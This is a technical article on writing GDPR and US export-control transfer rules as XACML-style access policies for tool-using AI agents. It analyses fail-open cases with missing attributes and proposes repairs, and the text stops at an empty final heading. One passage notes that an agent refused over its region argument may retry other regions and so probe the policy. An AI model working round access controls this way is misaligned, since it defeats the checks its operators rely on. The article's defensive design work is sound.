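# Data-Transfer Law as Runtime Access Policy for Tool-Using AI Agents

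## Transfer law, attribute-based access control and agents' tool calls

Data-transfer laws restrict when an organisation may send certain data to people or companies in another country, or let them see it. An organisation can enforce these laws with attribute-based access control (ABAC), a computer security method that allows or denies each request for data based on properties of the requester, the data, the operation and the circumstances. The organisation writes the legal conditions as rules, and software checks each request against them before any data moves. An AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, complicates this because it chooses the tools, writes the arguments and decides the order of its requests as it goes.

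### Why states restrict transfers

A regulator's powers mostly stop at the border. Once a company abroad holds a record, authorities in the country the record came from may have no practical way to inspect the company, order it to delete the record or obtain compensation for the person the record describes. Without transfer rules, a firm could also avoid a strict privacy law by moving its records to a country with a lax one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits transfers largely for these reasons. A company that receives data may also have to hand it to its own country's security services. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of this risk. Other laws are meant to protect national security. United States export controls keep technical data about weapons from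 foreign nationals, and some newer American and Chinese rules apply once a data set covers enough people.

A transfer means making regulated data available to a separate recipient in another country. The exporter is the organisation that makes the data available, and the importer is the organisation that receives it. If a support engineer in another country opens a customer record, the exporter has made the data available there, even if no file has moved. Each law has its own test for when a transfer has taken place.

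Most of these laws attach conditions to transfers and forbid only some outright. Under the GDPR, for example, an exporter may rely on an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country, or a sector in it, protects personal data well enough. Without one, the exporter and importer may sign standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved for this purpose. These conditions refer to facts about the parties, the data and the reason for the transfer. A computer can check many of those facts if somebody has recorded them, which is why ABAC is appealing here.

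### Attributes in place of names and roles

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and contains the definition that most later work uses. In this definition, a subject asks to perform an operation on an object, and the system grants or denies the request according to the attributes of the subject and object, environment conditions, and a set of policies written in those terms. The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, and the object is the data or system being protected. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: cardiology".

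Older access-control methods list permitted users by name or attach permissions to roles. With ABAC, a hospital can write one rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records, and the rule will also cover those who join next year. Hu and colleagues count this ability to handle unanticipated users among ABAC's main benefits.

Their treatment of location fits transfer law less well. They class a user's location as an environment condition, which they define as independent of subject and object. In a transfer, the data and each party have their own locations, so a policy with a single "location" value would be too coarse.

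### One request through XACML

OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains the best-known standard for building an ABAC system. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a language for policies and the components that evaluate and enforce them. A simple case shows how they fit together. A Dutch retailer keeps its customer records in Frankfurt, and an analyst at its Indian subsidiary, a separate company, opens one of them in an ordinary web application. OASIS lists 14 steps, which condense to these:

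1. The retailer's administrators write policies and load them into the *policy decision point*, the component that evaluates requests.
2. The analyst clicks on a customer's name. The web application acts as the *policy enforcement point*: it holds the request back and asks for a decision.
3. A translator, the *context handler*, turns the application's request (user number, record number, "read") into the standard's format and forwards it to the decision point.
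4. The policy refers to attributes that the request lacks, such as which company employs the analyst and whether that company has signed standard contractual clauses. The decision point asks the context handler for them.
5. The context handler fetches the values from *policy information points*, which might be a staff directory and a register of contracts.
6. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision.
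7. The context handler translates the decision back, and the web application opens the record or refuses.

A policy consists of rules. Each rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and tests on attributes. The rule returns its effect if the tests are true, NotApplicable if they are false, and Indeterminate if an error prevents evaluation. The policy as a whole returns one of the same four results. NotApplicable then means that nothing in the policy covered the request, and Indeterminate means that the decision point could not reach an answer when evaluating the policy.

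Suppose the retailer's policy has two rules. A contract rule permits reading if standard contractual clauses cover the requester's company. A health rule denies reading if the record's category is "health", since the retailer sells some medical goods and wants those purchases to stay in Europe. For a health record both rules apply, and they disagree, so the policy needs a *combining algorithm*. Under deny-overrides, one Deny outweighs any number of Permits. Under first-applicable, the decision point works down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, which makes the author's ordering decisive. Here are the results with the contract rule at the top of the list:

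| Request | Deny-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses in force, category "health" | Deny | Permit |
| Clauses in force, category "orders" | Permit | Permit |
| Clauses in force, no category, MustBePresent false | Permit | Permit |
| Clauses in force, no category, MustBePresent true | Indeterminate | Permit |
| No clauses in force, category "orders" | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

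If the health rule were listed first, first-applicable would give the same results as deny-overrides in all five cases, so misplacing that one rule is enough to release the health records.

### Missing values, several values and what the enforcement point does

In two of the five cases, nobody had given the record a category, so the request supplied no value for an attribute that the policy refers to. The outcome for a missing attribute depends on a setting called MustBePresent. If it is false, which OASIS describes as the default, the decision point treats the attribute as an empty collection. Nothing in it equals "health", so the health rule does not apply and the contract rule's Permit stands. The system allows access because information is missing, which security engineers call failing open. If MustBePresent is true, the health rule returns Indeterminate, and deny-overrides makes the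 final result Indeterminate too, because the health rule might have produced a Deny.

The standard's security notes describe the same problem with a policy that allows access unless the subject is a credit risk. The directory that holds credit ratings may be offline, or the subject may have used privacy controls to hide the rating, and in either case the policy grants access to someone it should refuse. OASIS advises policy authors to avoid such negative rules where they can, but transfer law contains many of them because many of its provisions are permissions with exceptions.

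An Indeterminate or NotApplicable result still leaves the enforcement point with something to do, and XACML allows for different designs. A deny-biased enforcement point opens the record only on a Permit and refuses in every other case. A permit-biased one refuses only on a Deny. For the basic type, the standard leaves the behaviour undefined in both cases. With deny-overrides, a permit-biased enforcement point would open the record in four of the five rows above, including the one where no contract exists at all. (A remark in the non-binding security notes has every enforcement point refuse without an explicit Permit. It contradicts the binding definition of the permit-biased type.)

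Many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission. OASIS considers that safe only in a closed environment, where every application that makes requests uses exactly the syntax that the policies expect. Otherwise a difference in spelling can keep a prohibition from applying, as when a rule bars recipients in "IN" but the request gives the country as "India".

A decision can also carry *obligations*, which are operations the enforcement point must perform along with it. The retailer might permit the analyst's request only if the application masks the customer's street address and writes an entry in a transfer log. If the enforcement point cannot interpret or carry out an obligation, it must not grant access. The standard defines no obligations of its own, so "mask the address" works only if the policy's author and the builder of the enforcement point have agreed on what it means. Under the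 standard's wording, permit-biased enforcement points deny access only if they can carry out the obligations attached to a Deny, so a Deny with an unfamiliar obligation appears to result in access. In either design, the obligation takes effect when the data is released, and XACML cannot track a record after someone has read it.

An attribute can have several values at once, which XACML collects in a *bag*, an unordered collection that may contain duplicates. A match succeeds if any value in the bag passes the test. This makes prohibitions strict, so a record with the categories "orders" and "health" triggers the health rule, but it can make permissions too broad. Suppose a rule permits sending a report if the recipient's country is in the EU, and the report is going to both Dublin and Bengaluru. The bag of recipient countries contains Ireland and India, and because Ireland passes, the rule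 permits the whole request. The rule's author can require every value to pass, but an empty bag also passes that test, so the rule needs MustBePresent as well.

OASIS is replacing this version. Its *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft dated 18 February 2026, restates the model without tying it to XML, the markup format required for earlier XACML policies. Two companion drafts of the same date define the concrete formats. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) covers XML, and *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) covers JSON, which most web software now uses. In OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, the committee said it aimed to make the language accessible to more people, extend what it can express and simplify it where possible. ACAL keeps the four results and the division of labour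 between enforcement, decision and information points. It calls both obligations and non-binding advice "notices", and it lets a policy contain other policies directly. The retailer's two rules would need little change to work in ACAL or in Cedar, a newer policy language that some agent gateways use.

### The agent loop

The web application in the retailer's case offered the analyst a fixed set of screens and buttons. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) describes a small example of such a system, a university library with three operations: view, borrow and return. Each user has one of three roles and one of three departments, the library holds three types of item, and it is either open or closed. These values yield 162 distinguishable requests, few enough to list and mark individually as allowed or denied. The paper describes a finite system's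 access rules in this way, as a matrix with a one or a zero for every possible request. Real applications are much larger, but their developers still decide in advance what a user can ask for and which attributes come with each request.

In an agent, the software around the model sends it the *context*, a text with the user's task, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model's output may include a *tool call*, a structured request to act, for example to query a database. The software runs the call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it repeats until the model returns a final message for the user. OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the text the agent sends to the model grows with the conversation.

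For transfer law, the most important step in the loop is the one that sends a tool's output back to the model. The model runs on servers called the *inference endpoint*, which may be far from both the user and the data. The output is sent there in the next round, and again in each later round while it stays in the context. The analyst's web application fetched a record and showed it to the person who had asked, so it had no equivalent step.

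Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its understanding of the task. A server publishes a list of its tools, with a name, description and argument schema for each, and the agent's software sends the server calls that follow the schema. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The list of tools may also change while the system is running, so an agent may be able to call a tool that did not exist when the policy was written.

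One of the specification's examples is a tool named execute_sql, which takes a region in which to run a query and the query itself as free text. The agent's software can copy the region into a header of the web request, where a *gateway* (a service between agent and tools that can allow, refuse or log each call) can read it without opening the message. The tool's name now has to be in a header too, so that gateways can authorise calls based on it, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But most of the information needed to apply a transfer rule is in the query. With the same tool name and region, a call could return a count of orders or ten thousand home addresses, depending on the query.

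The model also writes the region argument, so a policy that trusts this argument relies on the agent to describe itself correctly. An XACML policy can instead require that an attribute come from a particular issuer, such as the retailer's own data catalogue, so that a value supplied by the model would not count. The choice of issuer matters more with agents because of how they handle refusals. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool reports a failed call with an explanation, and the protocol recommends passing that explanation to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Similarly, an Indeterminate result in XACML may name the missing attributes. OASIS warns that an adversary who can send unlimited requests can exploit even bare Permit and Deny answers. A model with no bad intent could do something similar when a call fails because of its region, since trying another region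 is an ordinary way to continue the task.

Neither MCP nor XACML keeps a record of earlier calls. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped sessions, so each request is now self-contained, and an XACML decision point evaluates each request against a fixed set of values. If a rule depends on what the agent has already read, another component has to keep that record and supply it as an attribute.

### The Dutch retailer's agent

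The analyst in India now asks an agent to find out why returns went up last month. The agent's software runs in Ireland, its model runs in the United States, and the customer records are still in Frankfurt, behind an enforcement point. The analyst's instruction goes to Ireland, where the software sends the context to the American endpoint. The model produces a database query, which the Irish software forwards to Frankfurt. The result comes back to Ireland and goes on to the United States for the next round. After one or more rounds, an answer appears on the analyst's screen, along with any customer details the model has included.

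A policy that decides on the query in Frankfurt would need roughly the following attributes.

| Attribute | Value or candidate values | More than one candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Germany | No |
| Category of the data | Whatever the query selects: orders, addresses, complaints | **Yes** |
| Operation | Read | No |
| Requester | The analyst; the agent; the subsidiary that employs the analyst | **Yes** |
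| Requester's location | India (analyst); Ireland (software); United States (model) | **Yes** |
| Exporter | The retailer; for the step to the United States, possibly the subsidiary, if it hired the model's provider | **Yes** |
| Importer | The subsidiary; the company that runs the model | **Yes** |
| Recipient's country | India; United States; Ireland, if a separate company runs the software | **Yes** |
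| Legal ground | Clauses with the subsidiary; a separate ground for the model's provider | **Yes** |
| Purpose | The analyst's task; the narrower aim of this one query | **Yes** |
| Time | The time of the request | No |

In the web application, most of the marked rows had one obvious value. The analyst was the requester, India was the place, and the application's screen determined the category of data. Hu and colleagues mostly assume that the subject is a human. They also allow the subject to be an autonomous service, and add that a computer must in general operate on behalf of a person or organisation. That is sensible, but it leaves three candidates for the requester and gives no way to choose among their locations.

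The most likely error is to check only the location of the server that makes the tool call. The call reaches Frankfurt from a server in Ireland. If the enforcement point infers the requester's location from the network address, as many systems do, the attribute has the single value "Ireland", and a rule that permits access from within the EU returns Permit. The records then go on to the United States and India, even though each component has worked correctly. Listing all three countries in the attribute would not prevent this by itself, because an ordinary match on the bag succeeds if any one value passes, and Ireland does.

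XACML allows a fuller description of the request. It has separate categories for the party that initiated a request, the party that will receive the results, any intermediary that passed the request along, the code that generated it and the machine that sent it. The retailer could enter the analyst as initiator, the Irish software as intermediary, and both the subsidiary and the model's provider as recipients, each with its own country. The call itself is a poor source for these values. MCP requires every request to identify the client software, but the published example gives only a name and a version number, not the user or the place where the model runs. The retailer would need its own policy information point, such as a register that links each agent to its user and its inference endpoint. It would also need a lawyer's view on whether the company behind that endpoint counts as a recipient,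 because that determines whether the request should list the United States at all.

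## The XACML profile for United States export controls

OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Export Compliance-US (EC-US) Profile Version 1.0* (2015) defines standard attributes for one body of transfer law, United States export controls. A profile sets the names and values of attributes for a particular use without changing XACML itself. Two of the EC-US profile's three editors worked for the aircraft makers Boeing and Bell Helicopter. One of its two sample policies grants access to an AI agent whose nationality is missing.

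### When showing a document counts as an export

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many commercial goods, software and technologies. Both apply to information as well as hardware. Under the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a company must get approval before exporting, unless an exemption applies. The ITAR text on eCFR, the government's website of federal regulations, also requires a licence to show or describe technical data to a foreign person by any means of transmission.

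The foreign person can be in the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled drawing to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India because of the colleague's nationality, even if the data never leaves the building. This is known as a *deemed export*. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. An agent that displays the drawing's contents on the colleague's screen could also cause a deemed export.

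The two departments count nationality differently. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR wording reproduced by CustomsMobile, a trade-regulation website, a release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A release to a Canadian citizen who was once an Iranian citizen would therefore be an export only to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

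### The twelve attributes

The profile defines seven attributes for the resource (the document or other item) and five for the subject.

| Attribute | Describes | Value | Sample policy that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| jurisdiction | Resource | "ITAR" or "EAR" | TA-XYZ-00 |
| eccn | Resource | EAR classification number, such as "3A001.b.1" | 3A980 |
| usml | Resource | Munitions List category, such as "VIII(h)" | TA-XYZ-00 |
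| authority-to-export | Resource | Licence type or number, or "NLR" (no licence required) | Neither |
| effective-date | Resource | Date the licence takes effect | Neither |
| expiration-date | Resource | Date the licence expires | Neither |
| work-effort | Resource | Project or contract | Neither |
| nationality | Subject | Every citizenship, plus country of birth | TA-XYZ-00 |
| current-nationality | Subject | Most recent citizenship | 3A980 |
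| location | Subject | Country where the person is now | 3A980 |
| organization | Subject | Employer or principal | TA-XYZ-00 |
| us-person | Subject | True or false | Neither |

The profile has two nationality attributes because the departments treat nationality differently. John Tolbert, one of the editors, assigned the current nationality to EAR decisions and all nationalities to ITAR decisions in *FW*, an email he sent to the OASIS committee while the profile was still a draft (Tolbert, 2009).

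The definitions only approximate the law. Neither nationality attribute includes permanent residency, which counts under both the EAR and ITAR. The EAR treats a Syrian citizen who later became a permanent resident of France as French, but current-nationality would still be "SY". Under ITAR, the omission can make a policy too permissive. If a Canadian-born citizen is a permanent resident of China, the nationality attribute contains only "CA", so a policy that relies on it will not account for China.

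OASIS warns in a disclaimer that using the profile does not amount to compliance, that the profile is not meant as a legally correct interpretation, and that neither the responsible agencies nor any legal expert in the field has reviewed it. A company therefore needs its own lawyers to check the attributes as well as the policies.

### The two sample policies

The 3A980 policy deals with voice-print identification equipment, which has that number in the Commerce Department's list. In pseudocode:

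```
countries = current-nationality combined with location

if eccn starts with "3A980"
   and (any of countries is in {SD, SY}
        or any of countries is in {IR, PK}):
    Deny
otherwise:
    NotApplicable
```

The codes stand for Sudan and Syria, which OASIS uses to illustrate anti-terrorism controls, and Iran and Pakistan, which it uses to illustrate nuclear non-proliferation controls. The policy returns Deny for a Syrian citizen in Canada and for a Canadian citizen in Syria. It also returns Deny for a Syrian citizen with a green card because it never checks the us-person attribute, although U.S. permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rules, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

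TA-XYZ-00 implements a fictional Technical Assistance Agreement, a kind of ITAR licence, with one Brazilian and one Canadian company:

```
if resource ID ends in "EXP"
   and jurisdiction = "ITAR"
   and organization = "BrazilEnterprise" or "CanadianEnterprise"
   and usml = "VIII(h)"
   and nationality is a subset of {BR, CA}:
    Permit
otherwise:
    NotApplicable
```

Unlike an ordinary XACML match, the subset test requires every value to pass. An employee with Canadian and Iranian citizenship fails because "IR" is outside the permitted set, which is the right result for ITAR. In a note, OASIS also requires the request to contain the person's complete set of nationalities, including country of birth. If the staff directory lists only "CA" for this employee, the policy returns Permit.

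In OASIS's English summary, the agreement lets employees *view* the documents. The policy itself does not restrict the operation, so it would also permit editing, copying or forwarding them. This would make no difference in an application with only a "view" button, but an agent may have tools for all four operations.

### An agent with an employer and no nationality

Suppose CanadianEnterprise runs an agent under a service account. The company's directory lists an organization for the account but no nationality or location, since those fields are for people. Both sample policies set MustBePresent to false for every attribute, so each missing attribute becomes an empty bag.

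The agent first requests a 3A980 manual. The definitions in Appendix A of the XACML standard determine the result:

1. The policy combines current-nationality and location with the *union* function, which returns all elements of the bags it receives. The union of two empty bags is empty.
2. It compares the result with each country list using *any-of-any*. This function tests every possible pair of values, one from each bag, and joins the results with *or*. An empty bag yields no pairs.
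3. With no arguments, *or* returns False. Both country tests are therefore False, and so is the rule's condition.
4. The rule returns NotApplicable. The policy has no other rule, so it returns NotApplicable too.

A deny-biased enforcement point would refuse the agent at this stage if no other policy applied. But the 3A980 policy never returns Permit, so a company using such an enforcement point needs another policy that lets its staff read anything. That policy might permit every employee of CanadianEnterprise to read engineering files. The agent would then receive a Permit because its organization matches, and the prohibition that should have overridden that Permit does not apply.

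Next the agent requests a document covered by TA-XYZ-00. The resource ID, jurisdiction, organization and Munitions List category all match, so only the nationality test remains. The *subset* function returns True if and only if its first argument is a subset of its second. OASIS makes no exception for an empty bag, so an empty bag counts as a subset of any other, as the empty set does in mathematics. The condition is therefore True, and the policy returns Permit.

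Rewriting the test with XACML's *all-of-any* function would not help, because that function joins its results with *and*, which returns True when it has no arguments.

The TA-XYZ-00 result is the more serious of the two, since it needs no second policy and every type of enforcement point opens the document on a Permit. It also departs from what Tolbert, the profile's editor, intended. In 2009 Erik Rissanen, who edited the XACML standard, asked him about people in international waters and people without citizenship. Tolbert replied that, as he understood it, a company could not legally export to either, and that null values in those attributes "should yield a 'Deny' decision". Neither policy published in 2015 returns Deny for these null values.

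### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to set MustBePresent to true for nationality and location. Another is to count the values with XACML's *bag-size* function. TA-XYZ-00 would then require at least one nationality in addition to the subset test, and the 3A980 policy would have an added rule that denies access if either current-nationality or location is empty. The table compares these repairs. In it, every requester under TA-XYZ-00 works for CanadianEnterprise.

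| Policy | Requester | As published | MustBePresent true | Size check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A980 | Canadian in Canada | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
| 3A980 | Syrian, location missing | Deny | **Indeterminate** | Deny |
| 3A980 | Agent, both missing | **NotApplicable** | Indeterminate | Deny |
| TA-XYZ-00 | Canadian | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| TA-XYZ-00 | Canadian and Iranian, both listed | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
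| TA-XYZ-00 | Canadian and Iranian, only Canada listed | **Permit** | **Permit** | **Permit** |
| TA-XYZ-00 | Agent, nationality missing | **Permit** | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |

With MustBePresent set to false, the 3A980 policy denies access to a Syrian citizen whose location is unknown. Setting it to true makes the whole union Indeterminate because the location is missing, even though the nationality is known. A permit-biased enforcement point, which refuses only on a Deny, would then allow access to the manual. The policy author can avoid this by writing separate rules for nationality and location and combining them with deny-overrides, so that either rule can produce a Deny by itself.

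An Indeterminate result is useful because it can identify the missing attribute, and the standard lets the enforcement point add the value and resubmit the request. The size check in TA-XYZ-00 returns NotApplicable, the same result as when no agreement exists, so an administrator may not notice that a directory entry is incomplete. In the 3A980 policy, the size check returns Deny, which matches Tolbert's reply, but the log will record a refusal under export law when the real cause may be a blank field. All of these repairs also block legitimate staff whose records have gaps.

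No repair in the table detects an incomplete list of nationalities. To meet OASIS's condition, the company has to ask employees for their country of birth and all their citizenships, keep the answers current and make them available to the access-control system. Employees give up some privacy by disclosing this information, and OASIS warns that access decisions can also reveal private facts. Anyone who sees a Permit under TA-XYZ-00, for example, can infer something about the employee's citizenship.

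The document's classification may also be missing. If an agent summarises a 3A980 manual in a new file, the file has no classification number until a person or program assigns one, so the 3A980 rule will not match it. Making the number mandatory would cause errors for every munitions document, since those have a Munitions List category instead. The policy author can avoid this by adding a test that jurisdiction equals "EAR" to the same group of tests. That test is False for a munitions document, and one False stops the group from matching even if another test is Indeterminate. For this to work on new files, jurisdiction must be mandatory too, so the company has to label everything its agents write. TA-XYZ-00 handles a missing category safely, because the file fails the test for "VIII(h)" and gets no Permit.

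### Whose nationality the request should carry

These repairs stop the agent from reading controlled documents, but an agent that can never read them is of little use to an aerospace company. The remaining option is to take the attributes from people. An agent has no citizenship, and export law concerns the people who receive the data, so the request should list the nationalities of everyone who will see the result, usually including the person who gave the agent its task.

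XACML's separate categories for initiator and intermediary allow this without changes to the sample policies, which use only the attributes of the initiator (called the *access subject* in the standard). If a Canadian engineer asks the agent for a drawing, the access subject should be the engineer. A gateway that identifies the caller only by the agent's service account will probably enter the agent instead. The sample policies will then not check the engineer's attributes, even if the gateway records the engineer elsewhere in the request.

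The Department of State already requires a company that exports under an ITAR exemption to keep a record that includes the name of the natural person responsible for the transaction, the recipient's name and address, the stated end use and the method of transmission. An exporter that lets agents use such exemptions therefore needs to link each export to a named person.

Checking only the user's attributes can still give the wrong result. A Canadian engineer may tell the agent to post its findings in a project channel that an Iranian colleague reads. The policy would approve the engineer, and the colleague would receive the data. An agent that runs every night without a user has the same problem, because the nationality of the employee who maintains it does not indicate who reads its reports. Staff at the company running the model may also be able to see the data, depending on where and how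 the model runs.

Putting all the recipients' nationalities into one bag makes the subset test fail if anyone has a nationality outside the permitted set, but it misses a recipient whose nationality is blank. If the recipients are a Canadian engineer and a colleague of unknown nationality, the bag contains only "CA", so the attribute is present, the size is one and the policy returns Permit. It is safer to send a separate request for each recipient and release the data only if every one returns Permit. This takes more requests, and the company has to know who the recipients are before the agent reads anything.

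The us-person attribute is a risky shortcut in policies for agents. A company incorporated in the United States is itself a US person, as the University of Pittsburgh's staff guidance, *Deemed Exports*, notes, so an administrator might reasonably set the attribute to true for an agent the company operates. A policy that exempts US persons would then give the agent controlled data regardless of the nationality of the employee using it.

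### Vocabularies, readable rules and licence dates

The profile does solve some common problems in transfer policies. Country attributes must use two-letter codes, which rules out mismatches such as "India" for "IN". Tolbert first wanted to let each implementer choose between two and three letters, but Rissanen suggested the stricter rule that OASIS adopted. For organizations, OASIS only recommends a common scheme, such as DUNS numbers, which identify companies. A common scheme matters because names can vary even within the profile's own example, where the policy tests for "BrazilEnterprise" but the explanation beneath it has "BrazilianEnterprise". An exact comparison would treat these as two companies.

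An auditor can also compare the rules with the law. The TA-XYZ-00 policy shares its identifier with the agreement it implements, and each line of the pseudocode corresponds to a term that a licensing officer would recognise. If a reviewer asks why a Brazilian engineer could open a drawing, the company can point to the agreement and the attribute values that satisfied it. This is much harder when a language model has evaluated the request from a written description of the law.

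The licence dates let a policy end access automatically, although neither sample uses them. XACML guarantees that a current date is available for every decision. A date comparison needs exactly one value, and the standard function that extracts it returns Indeterminate if the bag is empty, so a missing expiry date, unlike a missing nationality, does not lead to a Permit. However, the profile attaches the dates to the document. If a drawing is shared under a Canadian agreement that ends in 2027 and a Brazilian one that ends in 2029, it has two expiry dates in an unordered bag, and nothing connects either date to its agreement. Writing the dates into each agreement's policy avoids this problem.

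Even a policy with the correct licence dates can become outdated, because the State Department may revoke, suspend or amend a licence without prior notice, for example if it believes that a party has violated the terms. The decision point will keep returning Permit until someone withdraws the policy or updates a licence register that the policy consults.

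## The GDPR's transfer rules written as access policy

An ITAR licence names the companies, countries and items it covers, so a policy author can copy its terms almost line by line. The GDPR's transfer rules, in Chapter V, mostly work without licences. The exporter decides whether it meets one of the conditions for a transfer, and must be able to justify that decision to a regulator later. A policy author who encodes Chapter V by hand therefore has to include the reasoning a company would otherwise do on paper, starting with whether there is a transfer at all.

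### Three criteria for a transfer

The GDPR does not define "transfer". The EU's national privacy regulators work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) supply a definition with three criteria, all of which must be met:

1. The exporter is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
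2. The exporter discloses personal data, or otherwise makes it available, to another organisation, the importer.
3. The importer is in a third country, meaning one outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It does not matter whether the GDPR also applies to the importer.

Each party must be either a *controller*, which decides why and how to process the data, or a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. (International organisations also count as importers, wherever they are.)

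The first criterion depends on the processing, so a policy cannot evaluate it from the exporter's address. An online shop outside the EEA that targets customers there is subject to the GDPR for their orders. If it passes those orders to a processor that is also outside the EEA, it makes a transfer.

The second criterion can be met before any data is read. The EDPB lists creating an account, granting rights to an existing account and supplying the password to a file as ways to make data available. On this reading, the Dutch retailer may have made its customer records available to the Indian subsidiary when an administrator gave the agent's account read access, before the agent made any tool calls. A decision point that evaluates only reads would then act too late. The retailer could apply the same policy to the granting of access rights, or issue accounts that have no access to records until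 the decision point permits a specific request.

### Where a location attribute goes wrong

The EDPB's examples show why an access policy can't simply require a transfer ground whenever the user or the data's destination is outside the EEA.

| Example | User is in | Data goes to | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George, employed by a Polish company, reads its database on a business trip | Third country | Third country | **No** |
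| A foreign support firm reads a client's data stored in the EU | Third country | Third country | **Yes** |
| Maria, in Italy, types her address into a foreign shop's website | EEA | Third country | **No** |
| A European travel agency sends Maria's booking to a New York hotel | EEA | Third country | **Yes** |
| An Irish subsidiary stores staff data in its foreign parent's database | EEA | Third country | **Yes** |
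| A Danish company gives data to an EU processor with a foreign parent | EEA | EEA | **No** |

George and the support firm have the same values in both location columns but opposite results, as do Maria and the travel agency. No rule that uses only these two attributes can decide all four cases correctly.

George's access is not a transfer because he is part of the company that controls the data, so there is no separate importer. Maria's order is not a transfer because a person who gives out their own data is neither a controller nor a processor, so there is no exporter. The policy therefore needs two inputs: which organisation each party belongs to, and whether the data came from an organisation or from the person concerned.

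In the EDPB's draft, George travelled to India, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Suppose an employee of the Dutch retailer visits the subsidiary's analyst in Bengaluru, and both open the same customer record. Only the analyst's access is a transfer, because the analyst works for a separate company. The EDPB's example concerns a short trip, but a commentary in the National Law Review notes that the EDPB has not ruled out the same reasoning for employees who live abroad.

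Location still matters for security. The EDPB warns that processing data abroad can carry the same risks of government access whether or not it involves a transfer, and that a company may conclude that its staff cannot take their laptops to certain countries. The retailer should write such restrictions as a separate rule, so that the log does not record a security refusal as a missing transfer ground.

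An agent can turn both exempt cases into transfers. If George asks an agent whose model belongs to an American company to summarise the database, his employer makes the data available to that company. If Maria types her address into a European retailer's chatbot, she discloses it to the retailer herself, but the retailer becomes the exporter when its software sends her message to a provider abroad. The EDPB similarly regards cookies as a transmission by the website's operator, not by the visitor.

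### Two meanings of "legal basis"

Privacy lawyers use "legal basis" to mean a ground that makes processing lawful under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override. An exporter needs one of these for any use of personal data, even when it keeps the data in-house.

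A transfer also needs a ground under Chapter V, which offers three routes:

- **Article 45:** an adequacy decision covers the importer.
- **Article 46:** the exporter and importer have put appropriate safeguards in place. Standard contractual clauses are the best-known kind. Others include binding corporate rules, which are internal privacy rules that regulators approve for a corporate group, and approved codes of conduct and certification schemes.
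- **Article 49:** a derogation, or exception, applies in a specific situation. The situations include explicit consent to the transfer, necessity for a contract with the person or in their interest, important reasons of public interest, and legal claims.

Consent and contract appear in both Article 6 and Article 49 with different conditions, so they are easy to confuse when designing attributes. A customer who agrees to receive a newsletter has given consent under Article 6, but Article 49 requires explicit consent to the transfer itself, after the exporter has explained the risks of sending the data without an adequacy decision or safeguards. If the retailer's catalogue records only "legal-basis = consent", a transfer policy could treat the newsletter sign-up as permission to send the customer's address to India. Using two attributes, such as "processing-ground" and "transfer-ground", prevents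 this.

### The formula

With those pieces, the decision fits into one logical formula:

```
Allow = not Personal
        or (Lawful and (not Transfer
                        or Adequacy
                        or Safeguards
                        or Derogation))

where Transfer = ExporterUnderGDPR
                 and SeparateImporter
                 and ThirdCountry
```

*Personal* is true if the data relates to an identifiable person. *Lawful* covers the Article 6 ground and the GDPR's other general requirements, such as security and using only the data necessary for the purpose. *Adequacy*, *Safeguards* and *Derogation* stand for Articles 45, 46 and 49. The formula applies to one disclosure to one recipient, so the software evaluates it again for each further recipient.

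A literal translation into XACML would fail open if the recipient's country were missing and MustBePresent were false. *Transfer* would be False, so "not Transfer" would be True, and the policy would allow the disclosure.

The policy's author can avoid this by replacing each negative condition with a positive one that the request must satisfy. Instead of "not Transfer", the policy would require that the recipient's country be on a list of the 30 EEA states or that the recipient belong to the exporter's own organisation. A request that left both the country and the employer blank would fail. Instead of "not Personal", the policy would require a data-catalogue label marking the data as non-personal.

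It also helps to give each Chapter V route its own Permit rule and combine the rules with *permit-overrides*, under which one Permit outweighs any other result. If the register of adequacy decisions is offline, the Article 45 rule returns Indeterminate, but the Article 46 rule can still return Permit. Each rule must repeat the test for *Lawful*, because otherwise a valid contract with the importer would be enough to permit processing that had no Article 6 ground.

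### *Schrems II* and the transfer impact assessment

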